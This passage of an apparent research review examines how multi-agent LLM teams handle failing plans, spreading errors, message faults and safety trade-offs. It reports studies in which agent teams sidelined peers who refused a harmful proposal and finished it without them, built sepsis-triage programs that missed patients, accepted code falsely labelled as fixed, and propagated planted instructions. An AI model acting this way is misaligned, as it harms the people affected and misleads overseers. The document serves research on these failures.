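| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), GPT-5 mini | 28.8 | 63.4 |
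| SQuAD 2.0, GPT-OSS-120B | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 44.8 |

The layered teams also used 46 to 79 per cent fewer tokens than the flat ones, whereas the hierarchical teams that wrote laptop reports used more than their flat counterpart. The flat teams in the two experiments worked very differently, which makes the results less contradictory. In Wang and colleagues' flat teams, seven agents held a discussion of up to three rounds, while the flat team in the laptop experiment passed its work along only once.

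### When the manager can check the work

To reconcile these results, Agachan and colleagues suggest that the power to send work back should help when the manager can verify the work and do harm when it can only offer an opinion. Their experiment could not test the first half of this hypothesis. The specifications were the only part of the reports that the researchers could check against a correct answer, and 85 of the 86 reports restated all of them correctly, so managers had almost no specification errors to fix.

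Some researchers argue that hierarchical teams have done better on short questions with verifiable answers, and flat teams on open-ended or social ones. But in the results of Muralidharan and colleagues, flat teams had their clearest lead on questions with an answer key. Only the experimenters had the key, however, so the leader's review was still an opinion based on the other agents' responses.

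The hypothesis is more plausible if it applies only when the manager can check the work itself. On MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0, a reviewer can look for the answer in the supplied text, and the layered teams won with every model. MuSR includes murder mysteries in which the clues are spread through a long story and a single clue is rarely enough to identify the murderer. On MuSR, the layered teams lost with two of the three models.

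Verification may not explain all of that pattern. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the text doesn't answer. The flat teams declined to answer these at most 3 per cent of the time, compared with 19 to 37 per cent for the layered teams in the table. If half of the questions were unanswerable, this difference would account for about 18 of the 32 points that GPT-OSS-120B gained, but only 10 of the 35 that GPT-5 mini gained. The scoring also penalises extra words, so a correct one-word answer inside a ten-word sentence gets 18 points out of 100. A layered team could therefore gain points by giving shorter answers, even if it checked them no better.

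Two broader comparisons provide little support for the hypothesis. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave teams equal computing budgets on tasks with objective tests of success. One type of team had a central agent that coordinated and checked the others, and another consisted of peers who debated. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, compared a manager that could order a redo or a new plan with a network of agents that decided for themselves whether to do a task, split it or pass it on. These are the percentages of tasks completed or questions answered correctly:

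| Study and task | Central manager | Peers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, financial analysis | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, software repair | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, office tasks | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, planning in Minecraft | 28.2 | 33.2 |
| Peng and colleagues, competition mathematics | 61.9 | 48.1 |
| Peng and colleagues, graduate-level questions | 55.8 | 55.4 |
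| Peng and colleagues, mixed reasoning (BBH) | 21.7 | 95.3 |

Software repair is the task most like the shop team's, and its agents could run tests. Teams with a central manager and teams of peers did about equally well, and a single agent did slightly better than either, at 52.2 per cent, though each model's score came from only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused. Errors grew by a factor of 4.4 under a central manager and 7.8 among peers, but this measure did not significantly predict success after they accounted for other features of the teams.

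The large gap on BBH probably has little to do with authority. Peng and colleagues also ran a version in which a coordinator split each question into parts and sent nearly all of them to the manager's branch. Accuracy rose from 21.7 to 75.0 per cent, although the manager's powers were the same. The power to order a new plan is the closest these experiments come to letting a manager abandon a failing approach, but accuracy figures don't show how often the manager used that power or whether it helped.

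The value of letting a manager send work back depends partly on what the manager can check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes early evidence that an LLM acting as a referee can catch some errors and work through a checklist but can't reliably judge a paper as a whole. It also notes that the reviewer usually comes from the same model family as the author. A separate reviewer may still be better than none. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a model seemed to judge its own work less well than an independent observer did, even when spreadsheet software recalculated the agents' results.

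Calling an agent accountable for the result has little effect by itself. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) varied which agent was accountable while keeping the team's working procedure fixed. The choice mattered only when the finished work passed through that agent, and then only because it changed which model did the work. Accurate criticism may not be enough either, because the worker still has to respond to it well. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) proposes isolating that problem by using the same fixed rules to generate the feedback and to check whether the revision succeeded.

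A failed test rarely rules out the shop team's whole design. A manager with good tests could therefore be right to send the program back every time and still keep the team working on a hopeless design. A limit of two returns, like the one in the laptop experiment, would end that loop even if the manager never questioned the design.

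## Whether bad news reaches an agent that acts on it

A manager can cancel a failing plan only if it learns that the plan is failing. In the earlier voting examples, every agent read the test log, but a team that divides its work may leave the tests to one member. Four steps must then succeed before the team responds to a failure. An agent must run the test, and it must recognise that the result counts against the whole design, which is harder if the team agreed on the design too early. Its report must then reach an agent with the right to change the plan intact, and that agent must act on it. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all four succeed only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). If the agent that runs the tests can also stop the plan, no report is needed, and the remaining three steps all succeed 51 per cent of the time.

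Researchers have studied these steps by planting errors, damaging messages and setting tasks with conflicting goals. Their experiments show how information moves through a team, but the agents in them had no sunk cost to defend.

### How a claim spreads through a team

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, used a model of contagion to describe how a false claim spreads among LLM agents. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. In the next round it is

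sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏(1 − β·sⱼ(t))],

where the product ∏ runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The transmission rate β is the chance that a message from an agent that relies on the claim makes the reader rely on it too. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim again. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one message gets the claim across.

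While few agents rely on the claim, its reach grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round. Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network, which measures how strongly the links feed a claim back to agents that can pass it on again. The claim therefore spreads if

βρ > δ.

In a star of five agents, a hub exchanges messages with four outer agents. If the level of adoption is h at the hub and k at each outer agent, one round of messages delivers 4k to the hub and h to each outer agent. For the levels to stay in proportion, both amounts must be the same multiple ρ of the recipient's current level. Then 4k = ρh and h = ρk, so ρ² = 4 and ρ = 2. In a fully connected group of five, every agent reads the other four, so ρ = 4. Adoption changes each round by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, a claim would shrink by 10 per cent per round in the star (1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9) but grow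 by 10 per cent per round in the fully connected group (1 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1).

To estimate the real rates, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword with one of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each network:

| Network | ρ | β | δ | βρ | Agents reached (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100 |
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98 |
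| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92 |

The star and the fully connected group are both well above the threshold, with similar values of βρ. The fully connected group's eigenvalue is twice the star's, but each message was only about half as likely to pass the codeword on, perhaps because every agent had to read four messages at once. The worked example keeps β the same in both networks, so it exaggerates the difference between them.

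The one-way chain does not meet the condition, yet the codeword still reached 92 per cent of its agents. A claim in such a chain never returns to an agent that has already passed it on, so nothing amplifies it, but it can still travel from one end to the other. The condition is therefore a poor predictor of spread in small teams, where a claim needs only a few steps to reach everyone. The codeword had no meaning, so agents had no reason to correct it, and the near-zero correction rates are weak evidence of how well agents correct real mistakes.

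In a second test, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions. They tested teams built with six popular software packages. With five of the packages, the notice eventually spread to the whole team, even though some of the teams had a reviewer. Being in the instructions may have given the notice more weight than an ordinary mistake would have.

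In two packages that route work through a manager, an error that started with the manager produced an infection rate of 100 per cent. When the error started with a worker, the rate was 15.9 per cent in one package and 9.7 per cent in the other. For a manager with three workers, ρ is √3, so the model predicts that an error starting with the manager should have only about 1.7 times the early effect of one starting with a worker. The observed gap may be larger because the managers filtered out much of what the workers wrote, or because the software called on the affected worker too rarely for its error to spread.

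The coder that runs a test is usually the first to see it fail, while the manager often makes the case for the plan. If warnings spread the way these planted errors do, the manager's confidence will reach every coder, but a coder's warning may stop at the manager. The same structure that keeps one worker's mistakes from spreading to the team could also block that worker's correct objection.

Xie and colleagues also report that later corrections leave more to undo. A correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. This is almost true by definition, since the measure counts the faulty material that accumulates before the correction. It isn't evidence that agents resist late warnings more strongly.

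### When a report goes missing or loses its contents

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between agents. The agents worked on 100 tasks, including software repair and website administration, under three workflows. In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a final decision-maker. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor both instructs the worker and judges its evidence. The paper's "flat" workflow is the sequential one with an added link that carries the worker's evidence directly to the decision-maker. Because it still has a final decision-maker rather than a team of equals, the comparison is mainly about communication.

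The first row of this table covers all runs in which a fault took effect and the outcome is known. The other rows cover a matched subset with complete records of whether anything signalled the fault. All figures are percentages:

| | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded despite a fault | 3.3 | 3.2 | 53.0 |
| Runs that failed (subset) | 94.6 | 94.7 | 32.1 |
| Runs that failed silently (subset) | 17.6 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
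| Silent failures as a share of all failures (subset) | 18.6 | 18.1 | 51.6 |

Almost all of the flat workflow's advantage came from faults in the worker's handover of evidence. When the handover message went missing, the extra link raised the success rate by about 66.5 percentage points. When the fault came earlier, for example in the worker's instructions, the difference was less than one point, because both routes then depended on the same missing or faulty information. Having a supervisor made practically no difference. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main test affected the handover, so the contrast between 53 and 3 per cent partly reflects which faults Zhou and colleagues chose.

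In a silent failure, the fault raises no alarm and the run later fails. These failures were about equally common under all three workflows. They made up more than half of the flat workflow's failures only because the extra link had prevented most other kinds.

A shortened message is harder for software to detect than a missing one because it may look complete. Of the failures that followed shortened messages, 76 per cent were silent. In one run, the worker's message arrived without three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it anyway. Suppose a coder in the shop team reports that eleven tests passed and one failed because two customers both bought the last item. If only the first half of the report arrives, the manager will see that eleven tests passed and have no reason to ask further.

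Sending a second copy of a wrong report doesn't help, but checking the source again might. In the website tasks, agents could often retrieve a lost table again. In 110 runs with one model, the agent received a later table in 82, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. A manager that can run the shop's tests itself is therefore probably better protected from a wrong report than one that receives the same summary by two routes.

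### How much teams amplify errors

Kim and colleagues measured error amplification in two ways that are easy to confuse. The task-level factor is a team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent. The trace-level factor is the measure of extra work mentioned earlier, which they estimate from the amount of text in the agents' logs.

The current version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It puts the task-level factors at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, although its average success rates imply slightly lower values, which the table uses:

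| Team | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that work separately | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central manager | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Central manager, with links between workers | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Single agents failed 53 per cent of the time, so no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often, and the trace-level factor of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failed tasks. Teams with a central manager and teams of peers succeeded almost equally often, at 46.3 and 47.7 per cent.

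Kim and colleagues found signs that a manager helps prevent information from being lost. Agents left out facts they had established earlier at a rate of 8.3 per cent under a central manager, 11.2 per cent among peers and 24.1 per cent when they worked separately. But extra links between agents can cause coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over tasks. The rate of these failures was 1.8 per cent under a central manager and 12.4 per cent when the workers could also contact one another.

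An older experiment found a clearer advantage for hierarchies. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent in each team produce subtle errors, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 per cent in flat teams and 23.7 per cent in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. The paper's conclusion reports larger drops for hierarchical teams, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for its two ways of introducing errors, but still ranks them as the most resilient.

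In one of the hierarchical systems, a judge heard a debate between two agents, only one of which was faulty. In one of the flat systems, a faulty assistant wrote the answers and one other agent checked them. The ranking may therefore depend less on the final agent's authority than on whether it sees an answer from a non-faulty agent. That would also fit the message-fault results, which depended on a second source of evidence.

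In the programming tests, Huang and colleagues found that errors did more damage when they came from the agent that assigned tasks. In one system, the team scored 25.3 out of 100 when that agent was faulty and 29.3 when the coder was. In another, the scores were 22.0 and 26.8. They also found that a code comment claiming a bug had been corrected could lead agents to accept code that was still wrong. If a coder keeps labeling its patches as fixes, an agent that reads the labels without running the tests may never learn that the design is still failing.

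### From noticing a problem to acting on it

An agent can also see a problem without changing what the team does. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks in which a business goal conflicted with safety or ethics. The teams generally did better on the business goal but worse on safety or ethics. In simulated consultancies, some agents refused to help with a harmful proposal. The others stopped emailing them and finished it without them.

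With Claude Opus 4.1, refusals by single agents explained only about 22 per cent of the gap in ethics scores. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to agents that worked on a narrow part of the problem and lost sight of the overall constraints, and to sound agents that failed to correct the others.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated the cause in more detail in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less per patient.

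No program could both catch 95 per cent of the cases and stay within the budget. The test group of 100 patients contained 28 cases, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 people, which would miss at least half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

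Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager split it into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders had no links to one another, and the manager coordinated them only through the assignments it wrote. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases the finished program caught. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams scored 59 points below the single agent. They scored 36 points below it with Opus 4.7 and 35 points below it with Opus 4.6. The gaps were only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and about 5 points with Opus 4.1.

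The gap doesn't measure the effect of authority alone, because the teams also differed from the single agent in size, communication and division of labour. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of it to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to act less on a problem because others could act. They had an LLM read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program and noticed harm less often than single agents did, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they noticed it. Across the five models, an agent noticed harm in about 27 per cent of ordinary team runs.

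A team of nine should be more likely than a lone agent to test the program, because any member can run the test. If a lone agent tests the program 90 per cent of the time, nine independent agents would match it even if each tested only 23 per cent of the time. So for a team to test less often than a lone agent, each member must become far less likely to run the test.

Srinivasan and colleagues then used mediation analysis to calculate how much of the safety gap these behaviours account for. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points above ordinary teams. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the program reduced the unexplained gap to 18.4 points. Adding whether any agent had noticed the harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding whether any had tried to fix it reduced it to 3.9. Together, the three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the gap.

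Most of that reduction came from the last step. In the same analysis, runs in which agents tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it scored about 28 points higher than runs with none of these behaviours. Runs in which agents tested and noticed harm but did nothing scored 8 points lower, presumably because bad programs give agents more harm to notice, not because noticing it makes a program worse.

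Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed testing, noticing and fixing, so their analysis can't show that those behaviours caused the higher scores. The LLM that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every positive label with a quotation.

The explanation worked less well on a second task, building a program to recommend news articles. Teams let through more misinformation than single agents, with safety scores 3 points lower for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points lower for the other models. The three behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the average gap, and even that could be due to chance. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on this one, so developers can't assume that a model that is safe in one team will be safe in another.

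### Why one named agent did better than a whole team on alert

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to make the teams behave more like single agents. In one, all nine agents shared a group chat. In another, the manager wrote a specification of the safety requirements for the complete program before dividing up the work. A third made one of the eight coders the safety lead, with responsibility for the complete program and permission to change any file. The table shows how many points each arrangement scored above the ordinary team on the sepsis task:

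| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Specification | Safety lead | Lead and specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |

Only a safety lead combined with a written specification reliably brought teams into the range of single agents. The two seem to work differently, since testing, noticing and fixing account for 76 per cent of the safety lead's average gain but only 6 per cent of the specification's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made coders more cautious in their own parts of the program but did not get them to test the whole.

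The group chat closed almost all of the gap for Mythos Preview, less than half of it for Opus 4.7 and none of it for Opus 4.6. A chat lets agents report problems but doesn't make any of them responsible for finding them.

Compulsory review was also unreliable. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders that reviewed one another, and review by the manager. In each version, a coder couldn't finish its part until the reviewer approved it. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the complete system didn't reliably help either. One likely reason is that a reviewer handled one part at a time. Every part can match its description while the complete program discharges patients with sepsis. A coder that revises only its own part also can't repair a fault elsewhere. The writers in the laptop experiment likewise changed only what the manager had returned.

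In another arrangement, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the complete program and was told to fix any problem anywhere in it. Each coder had much the same duty as the safety lead, but these teams did not close the gap. This is some of the best evidence for diffusion of responsibility, because the duty helped only when it belonged to one named agent.

Requiring coders to report safety problems to the manager also failed. The manager was supposed to decide what to do about them, but coders in ordinary teams seldom found any to report.

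A safety lead can also make a team more cautious than an ordinary single agent. Mythos Preview teams with a lead scored 19 points above the single agent. On this task, catching more cases generally means treating more patients, so the extra safety cost more money. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's trade-off between safety and cost as their target, and by that standard the lead was too cautious. An agent assigned to watch for failing plans might similarly abandon some sound ones.

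A third set of tasks included a flat team for comparison, which the sepsis and news experiments lacked. Agents wrote consulting proposals either in a flat team of eleven or in a hierarchy of twelve, where a partner delegated work through four managers. With Opus 4.7 and prompts that emphasised business, flat teams scored 0.81 points below a single agent on a seven-point ethics scale, and hierarchies scored 0.95 points below. When Srinivasan and colleagues used only the four scenarios with complete data, the gaps were 0.68 for flat teams and 0.51 for hierarchies, so neither structure was clearly better. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the chain of command raised the team's score above the single agent's. These experiments used only Claude models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

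These tasks involved faults and conflicts between safety and cost, but none required a team to abandon a plan it had already invested heavily in. A safety lead in the shop team would probably run the complete program and find that two customers can still buy the same last item. The successful leads in the sepsis experiment tried to fix the program when they found such faults. In the shop team, a fix could mean either replacing the design or writing a forty-first patch.

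## Rotating the leader or the decider

Even when the shop team's leader learns that a test has failed, it may treat the failure as one more fault to patch, as it has forty times before. The developers could pass the decision about whether to continue the plan to a different agent every ten rounds. A leader that didn't recognize the plan was failing would then keep the team on it only until that leader's turn ended.

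Suppose, as before, that a decider recognises the failing design with probability 0.4. A single agent that leads throughout and never revises its first judgement misses the failure with probability 0.6. Three agents that lead in turn and judge independently all miss it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so rotation raises the chance of stopping from 40 to 78 per cent. Letting any one of the three stop the plan gives the same chance of stopping without waiting for the lead to rotate. Both arrangements also drop more sound designs.

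This gain depends on the deciders making different mistakes. A single leader that judged the design afresh each time would do as well as three. Shared errors shrink the gain, as they do when any one agent can stop the plan. Three successors that run on different models, with errors correlated at r of about 0.4, all miss the failure 37 per cent of the time. Three copies of one model that read the same history, with r at about 0.9, all miss it 56 per cent of the time. Rotating among such copies therefore lowers the miss rate by only about 4 percentage points compared with a leader that never reconsiders, and does not lower it if their errors are identical.

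### What exactly changes hands

A developer can rotate the leader by changing an agent's title, its instructions, its context or the model it runs on. Each change could affect the decision differently.

Rotating the leader gives the right to decide to an agent that was already on the team, has read the same messages, and may have voted for the design itself. The new role may make that agent harder to persuade, which helps only if it already doubts the design. Moving responsibility to another agent may also do little to reduce persistence. o4-mini gave slightly more money to the failing division when a predecessor had chosen it, and Xiao and Yu's search agents persisted equally whether the notes in their context were attributed to them or to a previous assistant.

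New instructions can change what an agent does with the same evidence, as with the surgical chairs in Bai and colleagues' study. *ExRole* (2026) swapped roles and speaking orders among agents answering questions about several documents, to test whether behaviour depends on the role or on the agent holding it. The mix of actions in a role changed little when a different agent took it over, while the differences between roles were 48 to 60 times larger. So if the shop team's second leader receives the first leader's instructions unchanged, it will probably lead in much the same way.

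Clearing the new leader's context removes the old arguments for the design and the leader's earlier endorsements of it. It also removes the record of what has failed, unless someone passes that on. A different model might notice what the old one missed, but it might also be a worse judge.

### Replacing the banker on a bad loan

Banks provide the best human evidence, because a bad loan resembles a failing plan and banks often change who is in charge of it. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted how much a bank set aside for loan losses and how much bad debt it wrote off. Neither of these predicted turnover, so the losses don't seem to have driven the managers out. This fits the idea that newcomers drop commitments their predecessors would have defended. However, new managers can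 blame old losses on the previous management, which gives them a reason to write off too much, so the write-offs don't show how many of the loans were hopeless.

*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that changing the decision-maker and monitoring more closely both reduced escalation in commercial lending. But when the bank might intervene in either way, some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating and committed more to that borrower. A coding team could create the same problem by replacing its leader whenever the leader reports serious trouble. A leader instructed to finish the job itself would then have a reason to describe the trouble as minor.

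A fixed timetable avoids this, since a leader can't postpone its replacement by hiding bad news. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank in Argentina that recommended a loan officer stay with a client for at most three years. Officers rated their clients every month from 1 (lowest risk) to 5. Over the first two years with a client, their ratings became more optimistic than those of other banks and less useful for predicting default. At the end of the second year, clients rated 2 were no more likely to default than clients rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, with a handover close, the difference was 28 percentage points.

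Officers who ended up keeping a client beyond the third year showed the same change, so the prospect of a successor was enough to cause it. The bank's computer-generated ratings, over which the officers had no discretion, did not change this way. Hertzberg and colleagues attribute the effect to officers' concern for their careers. Officers managed smaller portfolios after a downgrade, but the reduction was two to four times larger if a successor exposed the bad news than if they had reported it themselves. A successor who reported bad news within six months of taking over suffered no penalty.

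An LLM agent on one coding job has no career, so knowing that another agent will succeed it may not make it more candid. Telling the leader in its prompt that another agent will check its reports after ten rounds might still have some effect, since models respond to such statements, but it would work more as an instruction to be accurate than as an incentive.

### Successors who adopt the old commitment

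A new decider can also take on the old decider's commitment. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) tested this in three experiments. In one, 55 students took over from a vice-president who had put $5 million into a division that then declined. They had to divide another $10 million between that division and a healthier one. Students who had imagined the vice-president's thoughts and feelings gave the declining division $5.29 million on average, while students told to stay objective gave it $3.87 million.

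Another experiment replaced the investment with a hiring decision. Students who had described a day in a manager's life from the manager's point of view were more generous with pay and holiday for a poor performer the manager had hired. In the last experiment, 33 economics students wrote about a time they had worked either with others or alone. Those who had written about working with others gave the declining division 5.45 million, and the rest gave it 3.33 million, although none of them knew anything personal about the predecessor.

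The samples were small, and in two of the three experiments the p-value was 0.04, just below the usual threshold. None of the experiments included people who had made the first decision themselves, so they can't show how much the psychological connection reduced the benefit of a new decider. Even the connected students divided the money almost evenly, so they did not strongly favour the original plan.

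Gunia and colleagues found that the students who had written about teamwork felt worse about themselves after seeing the bad results, which explained part of the difference in investments. An LLM may have no such feelings, but a successor that reads its predecessor's reasoning gets something like the instruction to take the predecessor's perspective. Its context includes the old leader's case for the design, and its prompt normally describes them as teammates.

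### Elections in LLM teams

No published experiment seems to have measured whether a change of leader gets an LLM team to abandon a failing plan. The closest ones measure how well a team does its task when the agents elect their leader.

In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2024) had three GPT-4 agents do housework in a simulated home. Each agent could see only the room it was in. In one version, the agents elected a new leader about every nine steps. These teams finished sooner than teams with a permanent leader, a difference that was statistically significant on a one-sided test, but they exchanged far more messages. Sometimes the agents had a sensible reason for their vote, such as choosing an agent that had just found a necessary item. More often, Guo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents had any reason for their votes. All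 the tasks were achievable, so an agent never had to give one up. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had agents harvest a shared resource that regrew after each cycle but ran out if they took too much, so a group could fail by carrying on as before. In groups with elections, four candidates each proposed a policy at the start of every cycle and the other agents voted. Across all the models tested, groups with elected leaders survived 35 per cent longer than groups with fixed leaders and harvested 17 per cent more in total.

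However, the figure for fixed leaders is an average over four characters that the prompts assigned, and the leader's character mattered more than elections did. These are the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful:

| Leader | Total harvest | Cycles survived (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected every cycle | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, average of the four below | 167 | 3.8 |
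| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

A permanent prosocial leader did better than elections, while a permanent competitive leader ruined the group almost at once. Elections are therefore useful mainly as a safeguard when developers can't tell in advance which kind of leader they have. The comparison is a little unfair to elections, because the groups that held them could include a competitive candidate, while the group under a permanent prosocial leader had no competitive member. In the groups with one candidate of each kind, the competitive candidate took 11.5 units per cycle, nearly twice the sustainable amount.

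Elections protect against a bad leader only if the voters can recognise one. In this task they could, and competitive candidates often received no votes. In the shop team, most of the agents favour the design, so an election might return the same leader or choose another who supports it. Rotation on a timetable would at least give the one agent that doubts the design a turn to decide.

Some systems keep the same leader throughout a task. In *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system for teams of different robots, each robot proposes a plan and gives a campaign speech, and the robots then elect a single leader so that they don't follow conflicting ones. At regular intervals, the robots report what they have learned and the leader revises the plan. Yu and colleagues report higher success rates than competing systems, even when goals changed partway through, so a fixed leader can evidently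 change a plan. But a new goal, such as fetching an apple instead of a phone, is a much clearer reason to change a plan than another failed patch in a coding task.

### An agent's attachment to its earlier answer

If a leader persists because its own past verdict is in its context, hiding that verdict might reduce persistence as much as replacing the leader. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of hiding a model's earlier answer to simple factual questions. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, chose between two latitudes for a city, sometimes received advice that supposedly came from another LLM, and then had a chance to change its answer. In some runs it could still see its first answer, while in others the experimenters had replaced that answer with "xx".

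The model changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent of the time when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and it received no advice against it. Some of the changes in the other runs were random variation, so a higher rate of change doesn't mean better judgement. But a leader that can read its own endorsement of a design would probably be slower to drop the design than the same model would be if it couldn't see that endorsement.

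Kumaran and colleagues also found that the models gave opposing advice more weight than its stated accuracy justified. An agent that is stubborn when nobody objects can therefore still yield too easily to an objection. Rotating the leader without introducing a new objection would address only the stubbornness.

Replacing the judge may not be enough if the same agent keeps doing the work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one agent answered questions and revised its answers when a reviewer rejected them. When the reviewer was the same model, 15 per cent of rejections led to a correct repair and 41 per cent led to no change. When the reviewer came from another model family, 43 per cent led to a correct repair and 14 per cent to no change. The outside reviewer detected fewer errors, but its rejections were better targeted. The same-model reviewer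 rejected 35 per cent of the answers that were already correct.

The agent's tendency to keep its answers also prevented harm. Self-review wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. The agent kept 15 of them, and the three it changed all became wrong. A coding agent with the same tendency would protect a sound plan from a poor reviewer, but it would also keep a failing plan that a good reviewer had rejected.

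### Starting from a fresh context

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a model judges its work better in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that the same model had written, each with five planted errors. The table gives percentages:

| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors |
|---|---|---|
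| Original session, one review | 28.3 | 26.2 |
| Original session, second review | 22.7 | 21.0 |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8 | 27.4 |
| New session, with the work alone | 27.1 | 31.5 |

On a score that combines both columns, a new session given only the work clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review in the original session could be due to chance. Song excluded one run of the single review because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Including that doubtful run would have made the lead statistically significant.

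The shop team's leader is like the repeated reviewer, since it judges the design after every failed patch with its earlier verdicts in view. These results suggest that reviewing the design in a new session would help the leader more than reviewing it again in the old one. But the results come from planted errors, which are separate faults in a finished piece of work, and a reviewer can list them all without considering whether the whole approach is wrong.

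In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a later experiment on the same material, Song (2026) added reviewers from other companies. One fresh review by Claude and one by another company's model together caught 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two fresh reviews by Claude. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, so the advantage may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

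A different model can also take over the work itself. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) let models alternate on a problem over several rounds. A pattern the paper calls strategic handover accounted for 30 to 57 per cent of the multi-round runs, depending on the task and model size. The paper attributes better results to this switching, but a model that takes over can either continue or abandon its predecessor's approach.

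### What a successor needs to know

Clearing the context completely can make rotation worse than keeping one leader. Suppose that half of all designs like the shop team's can work, and that each patch to a workable design has a 5 per cent chance of finishing the job. After n failed patches, the chance that the design is workable is

0.95ⁿ / (0.95ⁿ + 1).

After forty failures, the chance that patching can work is 11 per cent. A newcomer unaware of those failures would still put it at 50 per cent and could reasonably order another patch.

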